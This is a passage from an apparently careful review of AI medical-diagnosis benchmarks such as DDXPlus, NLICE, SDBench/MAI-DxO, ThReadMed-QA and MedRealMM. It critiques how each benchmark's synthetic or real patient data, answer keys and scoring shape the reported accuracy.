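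For DDXPlus, the researchers gave the program all of a patient's findings at once and answered "no" to any further question. They then removed diseases outside the chosen 49 from the program's list of possible diagnoses, an average of 1.78 per patient, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. They caution that the program may not have considered every absent symptom that could change the list.

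The researchers also discarded every patient whose true disease was missing from the program's differential. Some of these patients had too few findings to point to the disease, and in other cases the program was wrong. DDXPlus therefore lacks the patients for whom a better program would be most useful. All the tested systems included the true disease somewhere in their differentials for about 99% of patients or more, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had already removed the hardest cases.

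### A collapsed lung in last place

The 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) shows how these choices combine. Her chest pain is stabbing, came on quickly and rates 7 out of 10. It affects her upper chest and both breasts. She smokes, has chronic lung disease and has had a collapsed lung before, as have members of her family.

All four items in her history point to the lung, but her reference differential points to the heart:

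| Disease | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unstable angina | 0.262 |
| Stable angina | 0.201 |
| Possible heart attack | 0.160 |
| Acid reflux | 0.145 |
| Pericarditis | 0.091 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.082 |
| Spontaneous pneumothorax | 0.060 |

The five heart conditions together get about 80%, likely in part because her symptoms get worse with exertion and better with rest, which is typical of angina. But her record also lists chest pain even at rest. The two findings fit together poorly, and a doctor would ask her to explain. Independent draws can easily produce such a combination.

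The doctor who reviewed the case described a collapsed lung as "rare, but possible" in a woman of her age. The answer to many of the questions about her heart would be "no", but the doctor thought asking them would give medical staff more confidence in the system. The comment therefore supports using the differential as a training target.

Four systems then questioned this patient. One, trained only to name the true disease, asked five questions, all about pain or the location of a rash. It listed two diseases, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and pneumothorax. The doctor judged it the worst of the four because it asked too few questions and its differential was incomplete. Another system with the same training target asked 14 questions, including whether she had ever had a collapsed lung, and listed only pneumothorax. The doctor praised its questions, although it listed no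 heart conditions.

### Why the accuracy is so high

The system that the doctor ranked last used AARLC, a method by Yuan and Yu, and had the highest top-1 accuracy in the paper, 99.21%. It averaged 6.73 turns, which is fewer than six questions after the opening complaint, and collected only 32.78% of the positive evidence, meaning the symptoms and antecedents that the patients had. The other system trained on the true disease averaged 17.99 turns and collected 88.45% of the positive evidence, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.15%.

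The reference differentials put the true disease first for only somewhat more than 70% of patients, although the program that generated them had all the findings. That figure overstates the program's accuracy because it excludes the discarded patients. A system with a third of the evidence therefore named the disease far more often than this doctor-approved program did with all of it.

Part of this gap is by design, because the program was built for acute care and not to maximise top-1 accuracy. It puts extra emphasis on dangerous diseases, so it can rank a heart attack above a more likely but milder illness.

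The rest of the gap suggests that the trained systems learned regularities of the generator. This is an inference, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues did not test it, but the formula shows how it could happen. Leaving out age and sex, independence means that the most probable disease is the one with the highest value of

log p(d) + log p(e₁ | d) + log p(e₂ | d) + …

Each finding adds a fixed number of points to each disease's score, regardless of the patient's other findings. A system can learn these numbers from the million training patients without learning how symptoms interact. The pain scales help the system even more, because an answer of 3 rules out any disease with an average pain intensity of 7.

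Two results from 2026 support this explanation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, tested a system on 490 DDXPlus patients. The system counts how often each answer occurs with each disease in the training data and assumes findings are independent, as the generator does. It also uses a language model to help form its first guess. It reached about 96% top-1 accuracy after 3.6 questions. Replacing the language model with either of two others changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the accuracy probably came mostly from the counts. When no questions were asked, the language models diagnosed about 33% of patients correctly.

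In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built new test cases from DDXPlus records. They trained a logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up a weight for each finding, on about 80,000 cases from their generator. Given the full record, it produced exactly the right diagnosis for 99.5% of 200 patients with a single disease. The best of six language models did so for 76.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so for 30.0%.

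The models ran with little or no reasoning, were not told that each patient had only one disease, and lost credit for any extra diagnosis, so the results don't show that GPT-5.6 has less medical knowledge than a logistic regression. But the regression had no medical knowledge beyond its training cases, so those cases must contain nearly everything needed for a perfect score.

There is also some evidence that language models mostly use DDXPlus findings in a medically sensible way. For *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions between findings in the models' diagnoses. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid or shortcut-like. The invalid ones mostly involved absent symptoms. The suspicion about regularities therefore applies mainly to systems trained on DDXPlus. A proper test would require giving those systems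 patients who have the same 49 diseases but come from another source.

### NLICE and changed probabilities

Al-Ars and colleagues ran a partial version of such a test by changing the generator after training. Their dataset, NLICE, is named for the details it adds to each symptom: nature (such as a dry cough or one with mucus), location, intensity, chronology (frequency, duration and onset) and excitation (what triggers or worsens the symptom). Medical specialists at the company Medvice collected the statistics from the literature for 55 conditions and 137 symptoms.

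Naive Bayes reached a top-1 accuracy of 82.0% on NLICE, compared with 58.8% on SymCAT. Al-Ars and colleagues attribute the improvement to the added detail, but the SymCAT version has 801 conditions and NLICE has 55, so the comparison can't show how much the detail contributed. The generator assumes that symptoms are independent of one another given the condition. Al-Ars and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match practice and that naive Bayes makes the same assumption.

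To imitate real patients, researchers gave each disease up to five extra symptoms that the models had not seen with it in training. When these were as common as the disease's most frequent symptom, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 9.9% on SymCAT, but only from 82.0% to 76.9% on NLICE. A model can do fairly well on patients from its own generator and fail almost completely when the symptom table changes, though NLICE's more detailed symptoms seem to limit the drop.

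The results for a second method, random forest, are less clear. The paper reports that the method's accuracy on NLICE dropped from 82.0% to 81.5% when the symptom probabilities changed by 70%, but elsewhere it gives the starting accuracy as 97.4%, which would make the drop about 16 points. The higher starting figure is more plausible, since accuracy was 89.5% after a 10% change and declined steadily from there.

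The errors are also odd. On SymCAT, the models most often confused asthma with other breathing disorders, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and croup. On NLICE, they confused it with breast cancer, ear infections and urinary tract infections. Al-Ars and colleagues take this as a sign that the added detail helps separate similar diseases. But a doctor would find it much easier to forgive a model for confusing asthma with croup than with breast cancer.

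### The MedlinePlus set

Yuan and Yu built a dataset from MedlinePlus, a public health information website. They used a medical vocabulary to extract the relevant terms from articles that had sections on symptoms and tests. The dataset covers 893 diseases, 1,252 symptoms and 860 medical examinations. To generate a patient, the program picks a disease, with each equally likely, and draws a random number of its symptoms. On average, a patient has 6.5 symptoms, of which 2.9 are in the self-report, and 5.3 examinations.

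AARLC reached 96.2% accuracy on the MedlinePlus set after 3.41 questions, compared with 55.5% on 400 SymCAT diseases after about ten. The MedlinePlus set is much easier even though it has more than twice as many diseases, probably because of how it handles examinations. A "positive" blood test in this set seems to mean only that the article on the disease mentions blood tests.

In one example, a patient with Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease, reports a cough and joint pain. The system asks about blood tests and gets a negative answer, then asks about a complete blood count and gets a positive one. A complete blood count is a blood test, so these answers make no sense as results, but they would make sense if the system were working out which article the patient came from. A version of the system that asked fewer than one question per patient on average still picked the right one of 893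 diseases 77.2% of the time, which supports this reading.

### MDDial

In *MDDial*, Macherla, Luo and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first public English dataset of diagnostic dialogues. The invented cases come from MDD, which covers 12 diseases and 118 symptoms and has the same format as Muzhi. The researchers added only the wording. They wrote several sentence templates for each step of a conversation, with gaps for the symptom or disease, and a program filled the gaps and joined the sentences into 2,116 dialogues.

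The method produces grammatical English that few patients would speak. In one dialogue, the doctor asks about "First degree swelling of bilateral tonsils", and the patient replies, "Yes Doctor, I am feeling that as well." Macherla and colleagues acknowledge that the language is simpler and less varied than in real consultations. In testing, their simulated patient answers "no" to any question about a symptom outside the record, which avoids Muzhi's "not sure" answers but invents facts about the patient.

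After training on the dialogues, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, two small language models that predate ChatGPT, correctly diagnosed 28.7% and 47.5% of the test cases. Macherla and colleagues also proposed a reliability score, which counts a correct diagnosis only if the system asked enough questions about symptoms of that disease. Both models scored below 20% under a moderate threshold, so they reached most of their correct diagnoses without asking enough relevant questions.

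### The case for synthetic patients

Despite these faults, synthetic data has advantages. DDXPlus has 1,292,579 patients, about 1,800 times as many as Muzhi, enough to train a system on every disease it covers. Because the patients are not real, Fansi Tchango and colleagues could publish every record in full under an open licence. According to *H-DDx*, DDXPlus also has detailed symptoms, which hospital datasets often lack.

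The recorded disease in DDXPlus is also certain to be correct, unlike an online doctor's opinion, because the patient's findings are generated from it. A wrong answer can still be reasonable, as the case of the woman with the collapsed lung shows.

The greatest advantage of synthetic patients is that researchers can change one feature of a patient and keep everything else the same. Kesmen and colleagues merged DDXPlus records to create patients with up to four diseases and added one or two unrelated complaints to each, using frequencies from a population survey. They did the same with a set of decision rules for treating sick children. None of the six language models they tested identified the exact set of diseases in more than 10% of conversations.

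To find out why, they had GPT-5.6 question the same patients twice. Each patient had two equally severe diseases, and the opening complaint came from one disease in the first conversation and from the other in the second. GPT-5.6 found the disease behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other one. Researchers couldn't repeat a real patient's first visit with a different opening complaint. But the experiment still relies on invented medical data, because DDXPlus has no patients with two diseases. Kesmen and colleagues built their main test set using a language model's estimates of how often each pair of diseases occurs together.

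## Hospital records and published cases

Hospital records and published case reports describe real patients, and doctors have usually confirmed the diagnosis with tests. That makes the answer key more reliable than an online doctor's opinion. But a clinician writes much of the text after the encounter, often knowing how the illness turned out, so it can make the diagnosis look easier than it was.

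### What a clinician's record changes

In an invented case, a 46-year-old woman tells her family doctor, "I've felt rotten for a fortnight. I'm hot at night, my knee hurts from gardening, and I'm probably just run down." Ten days later, her hospital summary lists a known heart murmur, a tooth extraction five weeks earlier, two weeks of fever and night sweats, and small haemorrhages under the fingernails. Blood cultures grew streptococci, and ultrasound showed a growth on the mitral valve. She has infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves.

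The summary omits the knee and opens with the murmur and the tooth, neither of which the patient thought to mention. It also includes the blood cultures and the ultrasound, which were done because a doctor already suspected a heart problem. Recognising endocarditis from this summary is easier than first suspecting it, as the family doctor had to.

Deleting the diagnosis from such a record doesn't remove the hindsight, because whoever wrote the record chose the findings knowing the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues went further when they used a language model to turn discharge notes into patient speech, telling it to drop examination findings, test results and professional assessments. But the model still had only the symptoms a clinician had thought worth writing down.

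### Three sets of finished records

MSDiagnosis contains 2,225 Chinese electronic medical records. Hou, Chen and colleagues built it in 2024 to test diagnosis in three steps: primary, differential and final. Researchers can therefore see at which step a system goes wrong. This is closer to medical practice than asking for a single answer, but the system still doesn't choose which facts to collect.

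CMEMR is larger, with 10,450 Chinese records. Jia, Duan and colleagues (2025) created it in their medIKAL project to test a method that combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts. The method looks up a record's findings in the graph to get candidate diseases, adds the language model's initial predictions and ranks the combined list.

Open-XDDx is much smaller, with 570 public clinical notes. For each note, experts explained which findings support each disease in the differential. Evaluators can use these explanations to detect when a system names the right disease for a bad reason. Wu and colleagues list Open-XDDx under symptom inquiry, but the tested system reads the complete note and asks no questions, so the benchmark belongs under full-text diagnosis.

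MSDiagnosis and Open-XDDx use a similar technique to improve the answers. The language model reasons from the findings to a disease, then from the disease back to the findings it should produce. The second step is a sensible check for contradictions, but it can't reveal a symptom that the clinician never recorded.

Wu and colleagues do not give the number of diseases for any of the three in their comparison, so it is hard to judge how difficult the task is or how well a system could do by guessing.

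### How SDBench hides a finished case

SDBench uses published cases, but the tested system has to ask for the facts. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. They come from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, a teaching format in which a doctor reasons through a difficult case before colleagues reveal the answer. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormonally active tumour.

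The system first gets a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs have not helped her. On each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) answers questions and test requests using the whole case file, including the diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules, which limit each answer to what a clinician could learn from that particular question or test. It withholds scans until someone orders them and refuses vague requests such as "blood work". If a finding would settle the diagnosis on its own, the system must order the exact test that shows it.

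These rules remove much of the hindsight in the original articles, but the opening summary keeps some, because whoever wrote it chose which test results to include. Another case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his chest images. A patient this ill has dozens of test results, and the summary includes his haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, which is unusually high at 56.9%.

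The Gatekeeper also replies in clinical language. Nori and colleagues compare the exchange to reviewing a medical record and describe the Gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient. SDBench therefore tests whether a system can choose the right questions, but not whether it can get a clear answer from a frightened or forgetful person.

### Invented findings

No published case contains the result of every possible test. In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to a large share of requests because the file had no result. These replies gave away that the system had departed from the original doctors' approach, and they discouraged reasonable alternatives.

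Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. This avoids the problem of Muzhi's "not sure" replies.

To check the method, physicians reviewed 508 replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and, after discussion, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. They were looking for inappropriate replies and could not establish that the invented results were correct, because the patients had never had those tests.

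The Gatekeeper has the correct diagnosis on file when it invents a test result, so tests for the wrong diseases will probably come back negative. Real tests produce false positives and incidental findings that mislead doctors. SDBench may have too few of these, which would make wrong diagnoses easier to rule out than they are in a hospital. Nori and colleagues did not measure this.

The invented findings also complicate the "yes" that Wu and colleagues give SDBench under "real". The patients and diagnoses are real, but a machine summarized each exchange as it happened and invented some of the test results in it.

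### The price list and the judge

SDBench charges for every test to discourage a system from ordering everything. A language model translates each order into the billing codes that American doctors use, and the prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. More than 98% of the tests matched a code, and a language model estimated the remaining prices.

Each visit costs $300, which covers physical examination and any number of questions. Ordering a test ends the visit, so a system that asks more questions afterwards is charged for a second visit. This rewards taking a full history before ordering tests, which is also good medical practice.

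SDBench's prices are rough because they exclude patients' travel and the time doctors spend writing reports, and because costs differ between hospitals and countries. The benchmark also uses price as a proxy for all of a test's other drawbacks, including pain, danger and delay. It doesn't simulate a biopsy's risk of bleeding or the wait for its result.

A second language model, OpenAI's o3, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from one to five using a guide written by physicians. A score of four or more counts as correct. An answer passes if treatment would stay largely the same, so "bacterial endocarditis" can pass even if the published diagnosis names the bacterium. An answer that gets the type of disease right but the cause badly wrong scores three and fails.

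In-house physicians regraded 112 answers, half from the best AI system and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge about correctness in only five cases, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. This is reassuring because the judge and the best AI system both ran on o3, and a model might give higher scores to answers in its own style.

### The results of 2025

Nori and colleagues tested ordinary language models with a short instruction. They also tested their own system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth argues for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work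 for errors. The panel then agrees whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All the MAI-DxO versions in the table use o3. With this model, the panel mainly saved money. Without a budget limit, it cut the cost by 40% but raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose more with weaker models, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

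In one case, the panel saved money by asking a question before ordering tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

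Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the cases and was more cost-effective than physicians. The version that reached 85% cost more than twice as much per patient as the physicians did. The claim holds for that version if cost is measured per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900 for the physicians. Only the low-cost version was both more accurate and cheaper per patient than the physicians.

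### Whether the physicians had a fair chance

The 20% figure comes from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same Gatekeeper through a text chat and made 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases. The best physician got 41% right.

The physicians worked under hard conditions. They could not use search engines, other online sources or language models, because they might have found the answers in the original articles online. In practice, doctors look things up and ask colleagues. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, but SDBench counts a referral as no diagnosis. The researchers also asked the physicians to finish as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

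The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* also objected that the test is about "finding zebras, not recognising horses". Medical students learn to consider common diseases (horses) before rare ones (zebras), a habit that serves a family doctor's patients well but lowers scores on SDBench.

The AI results in the table cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' results cover only 56. This difference does not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. The research team also kept the 56 cases hidden while developing MAI-DxO, and most were published after the models' training data ended.

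Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Their 2025 results support only the narrow conclusion that, on very hard cases, the system did far better than a generalist working alone from memory.

### The study of October 2026

The journal *Science* published a new version of the study on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It added two things that the first version lacked, a group of physicians with reference materials and a set of more typical cases. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results:

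| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On cases from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Textbooks and internet searches raised the physicians' score by 14 points and narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, so the ban on them explains about a quarter of the original gap. If any physicians found the original articles online, that would also have raised their score and narrowed the gap. The physicians still worked alone, and none were specialists, although specialists or teams normally handle such cases.

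The emergency cases matter more for judging everyday use. On these, MAI-DxO led the physicians by 33 points, a smaller gap than on the journal cases but still a large one. The physicians did better than on the harder journal cases, while MAI-DxO did slightly worse. Most of MAI-DxO's advantage therefore does not depend on choosing exotic diseases.

These cases are only relatively ordinary. The benchmark's project page, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, lists the journal and MIMIC, a collection of anonymised American hospital records, as the two sources of real cases. It describes the MIMIC cases as closer in form to discharge summaries. These are probably the emergency cases. If so, they include the hindsight of a hospital summary. They also exclude patients whom emergency doctors examined and sent home.

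Another study found a smaller advantage in emergency care. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model received patients' profiles and histories without having to request them. The two studies used different models, cases and scoring rules, so the 12-point and 33-point gaps are not directly comparable.

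The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement in the 2026 results came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the panel of virtual doctors. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the gains from MAI-DxO were limited in emergency cases.

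The panel can still make a difference in a single case. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one from the paper. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

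The savings matter because language models tend to order expensive care. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) describes a comparison of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. In SDBench, o3 on its own cost 2.6 times as much as the physicians. 박 reports that MAI-DxO reduced the estimated cost to between a third and a half of that of existing systems.

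Other researchers can repeat the evaluation with the public code, but they must get a licence from the journal to use its cases, and complete training and accept a data agreement to use MIMIC. Only five invented cases are open to everyone.

All these figures come from simulations and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, do not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

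### What teaching cases leave out

Medical journals publish cases that doctors can learn from. Doctors learn nothing from a cough that clears up after a week, however often they see one. The best teaching cases have a misleading start and a surprising diagnosis. The diagnosis must also be firm, so patients whose illness was never explained rarely appear. This selection makes sense for education, but it means that the patients in published cases are a very unusual group.

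SDBench's journal cases include no healthy people and no one with a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a system finds disease in someone who doesn't have it (false positives). A system that assumed every patient was seriously ill would score no worse for it on these cases, but in a family practice it would frighten many people whose symptoms would soon go away.

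Unnecessary tests make the problem worse. The physicians in the 2025 study ordered about seven tests per case. If each of seven independent tests gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, a healthy person who has all seven has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. This may lead to a scan or a biopsy, which has its own risks.

Self-limiting illness, which gets better without treatment, also calls for an option that SDBench does not offer. A doctor can tell a patient to rest and come back in three days if the fever persists. Waiting costs almost nothing, and how the illness develops is often more informative than a test. In SDBench, a system can only ask, test or commit to a diagnosis, so it gets no credit for waiting when that is the right choice.

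## Patient self-report, real and simulated

Researchers use "self-report" for three kinds of text: a patient's own writing, a clinician's account rewritten in the first person, and a simulated patient's answers. All three can sound like a patient talking, but they preserve different aspects of how patients describe illness.

The woman with endocarditis told her family doctor about hot nights and a sore knee. A program that rewrites her hospital summary might produce: "I have had fevers and night sweats for two weeks. I have a heart murmur, and I had a tooth removed five weeks ago." A simulated patient might open with "I keep getting hot at night" and mention the tooth as soon as the system asks about dental work. The real woman might answer no to the same question because she has forgotten the extraction or thinks it can't matter.

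| | Patient's own words | Rewritten clinical note | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | present | mostly gone, since a clinician has clarified the symptoms | imitated in the wording, but the facts behind it are exact |
| Omission | whatever the patient forgets or hides | whatever the clinician left out | only what the designers withhold |
| Wrong emphasis | present | replaced by the clinician's priorities | depends on how the designers choose the opening complaint |
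| Worry | present | usually gone | a matter of tone at most |

These features can change the advice a system gives. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies. Its recommendations also shifted when patients played down their symptoms.

### Words that patients wrote

Three datasets contain patients' own words. *Enabling Patient-side Disease Prediction via the Integration of Patient Narratives* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses consultations collected from Haodf, a leading Chinese website for consulting doctors. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer questions. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains chats from the internet hospital of JD Health, a Chinese company,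 including the photographs that patients sent.

| Dataset | Size | Reference answer | Main weakness of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haodf | 29,326 consultations | the online doctor's diagnosis | the doctor did not examine the patient |
| ThReadMed-QA | 2,437 threads | a verified physician's replies | replies vary in completeness, and nobody confirmed a diagnosis |
| MedRealMM | 5,620 consultations | a checklist for each case, revised by physicians | it rates one reply and does not establish what was wrong |

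Of the three, only Haodf has a diagnosis as its answer key, so only Haodf fits the definition of full-text diagnosis. The other two measure whether a model replies to a patient as a good doctor would.

#### Haodf

Patients on Haodf answer questions about their symptoms, medicines, operations, radiotherapy, allergies and chronic diseases. They also give their age, sex, height, weight, any pregnancy and how long they have been ill. The questions probably reduce omissions, since some patients would never think to mention an old operation unprompted.

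Wu and colleagues' comparison describes Haodf as a general dataset with 190 diseases. All of them belong to six groups:

| Group | Consultations | Diseases | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cold | 1,413 | 29 | 404 |
| Diabetes | 4,157 | 41 | 390 |
| Coronary heart disease | 4,543 | 63 | 575 |
| Depression | 4,965 | 31 | 165 |
| Pneumonia | 6,143 | 29 | 549 |
| Lung cancer | 9,518 | 55 | 595 |

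(A token is a word or part of a word.) The groups add up to 30,739 consultations. The published total of 29,326 seems to leave out the colds, since it equals the sum of the other groups. The disease counts add up to 248 because some diseases appear in more than one group. Nearly a third of the consultations concern lung cancer, so the label "general" overstates the range of diseases covered.

The grouping is also medically odd. Su and colleagues list pulmonary nodules and lung adenocarcinoma as subcategories of pneumonia, but a nodule is a finding on a scan and an adenocarcinoma is a cancer. Patients with these labels have presumably had a scan, and many may know the result. Some of the form's fields also hint strongly at the diagnosis, since a patient who reports radiotherapy has probably had cancer and one who takes insulin has diabetes. The words in Haodf are real, but the form and labels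 suggest that they often come from people well past their first contact with a doctor.

The 2024 results fit this reading. Su and colleagues' system first chose one of the six groups and then ranked the diseases within it. It chose the right group for 81.1% of patients, but its recall for the specific disease was 13.5% at top-1 and 16.7% at top-10.

The second figure is suspiciously low. The groups contain 29 to 63 diseases each, so ten random picks from the right group would include the correct disease about 25% of the time. A system that found the right group for 81% of patients and then guessed at random within it would have a top-10 recall of about 20%. The published system did worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. A fault in the training or scoring is more likely than a complete lack of information in the patients' accounts, so the result is poor evidence of how informative those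 accounts are.

*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes patients' accounts as sparse, noisy and highly variable. Its system picks out the medically important keywords and uses them to retrieve the relevant part of a network of disease facts, which keeps ambiguous wording out of the search. But in a consultation, doctors often use an ambiguous phrase to decide what to ask next, and a system that only reads the patient's account can't ask follow-up questions.

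#### ThReadMed-QA

ThReadMed-QA keeps the follow-up questions. Munnangi and Savage started with about 1.8 million posts from 2015 to 2023 and looked for threads in which the original poster exchanged messages only with verified professionals. They found 9,741 with at least two follow-up questions, but professionals had answered only 58% of the questions in them. They kept the 2,437 threads in which every question was answered, which contain 8,204 questions. This selection overrepresents patients whose every question a physician thought worth answering.

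According to Munnangi and Savage, patients reveal important details gradually, ask for reassurance and build false beliefs into their questions. Hospital notes usually record none of this.

GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the physician's. An answer earned full marks only if it matched the physician's explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency. It earned half marks if it had one gap, such as a missing warning, and zero if it made a factual error that could cause harm or was dangerously more or less urgent than the physician's answer.

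On 948 questions from 238 threads, GPT-5, released in 2025, gave a fully correct answer 41.2% of the time and a wrong one 11.3% of the time. Its average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

Part of this decline could come from the way the test replays old conversations. A patient's second message responds to what the physician wrote, but the model sees it after its own first answer, which may have been quite different. Munnangi and Savage checked this by replacing the model's earlier answers with the physician's. Scores should have risen if the mismatch were causing the decline, but they fell for three of the five models, and GPT-5's score on the third question dropped to 50.0.

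They conclude that follow-up questions are harder. Another possibility is that the physicians' short answers influenced the models. Physicians averaged 62 words per answer, while GPT-5 averaged 386. A model given short answers earlier in the conversation may write shorter ones and lose points for leaving out warnings.

The scores also depend on how well GPT-4o grades. It was one of the five models tested, and Munnangi and Savage have left checking the scores it gave against physicians' ratings to future work. They acknowledge that forum replies are not equivalent to formal clinical documentation. If a physician forgot a warning, the standard for that question is lower, and a sensible model can look careless if the physician was too cautious.

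#### MedRealMM

Zhou and colleagues used real consultations rather than simulated patients, which they think often fail to capture how complex and unpredictable real patients are. They cut each consultation off just before an important reply from the doctor and had the model being tested write that reply. One language model found the points where the doctor had to use clinical judgement, and another checked that the patient's photographs mattered there. The consultations cover 64 hospital departments and average about seven turns.

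For each case, Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a checklist using the original doctor's reply, and physicians had it revised until they approved it. Each item has a weight, which is positive for good practice and negative for errors such as unsafe advice. The score is

score = sum of the weights of all items that apply / sum of the positive weights

with results below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a checklist has three good items worth 10, 8 and 5 points and one dangerous error worth −15. A reply that satisfies the first two good items scores 18/23, or 78%. If it also makes the error, it scores 3/23, or 13%.

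On the full set, the doctors' original replies scored higher than any of the 19 models. The best models satisfied more of the positive items than the doctors did, but they also made more of the listed errors. The doctors' lead was widest at the history-taking stage, where they scored about 70 and every model scored below 50. Doing well at that stage usually depends on asking for missing information, and the models tended to answer too soon.

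The doctors had worked under time pressure and a strict length limit. On a sample of 200 cases, their original replies scored 50.3, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 at 50.7. Doctors who had plenty of time and reference materials scored 60.1 on the same cases.

The checklists may favour both leading contenders, because the original doctors' replies helped shape the checklists and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the first drafts. Zhou and colleagues report that the revisions removed items too closely tied to the original reply. The automatic grader, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored Claude's replies lower than a panel of physicians did on another 200 cases, at 52.0 versus 59.5.

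Photographs raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, partly because Zhou and colleagues chose moments when the images mattered. The gain also shows how much information a text-only benchmark can leave out, since a patient can send a picture of a rash they can't describe.

### A hospital note in the first person

MIMIC-SR-ICD11 has 119,178 "self-reports", by far the most in the comparison. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote them all from discharge notes, following instructions that medical students had developed using ten sample notes. Wu and colleagues correctly call the reports synthetic in their limitations section, but in their conclusion they describe the dataset as built from "patient-authored self-reports".

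Wu and colleagues argue that self-reports keep details that standardised hospital records weaken or leave out, such as how an illness developed and what makes a pain better or worse. This is a good argument for collecting real self-reports, but it doesn't apply to theirs, which gpt-4o-mini generated from the clinicians' notes alone.

The language is also unlike most people's first message to a doctor. An average report has about seven sentences of 22 tokens each. Its Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs, is 12.9, equivalent to the end of secondary school. Wu and colleagues describe the style as "natural but domain-rich patient language". A simpler explanation is that much of the clinicians' vocabulary remained after the rewriting.

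#### The quality check

Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, rated 10,000 reports on a scale of one to five. (A table caption names GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1.) The models compared each report with the statements attributed to the patient in the hospital record. Clinical correctness counted for 40% of the overall score, faithfulness to the record for 30%, fit with the patient's background for 20% and realism for 10%.

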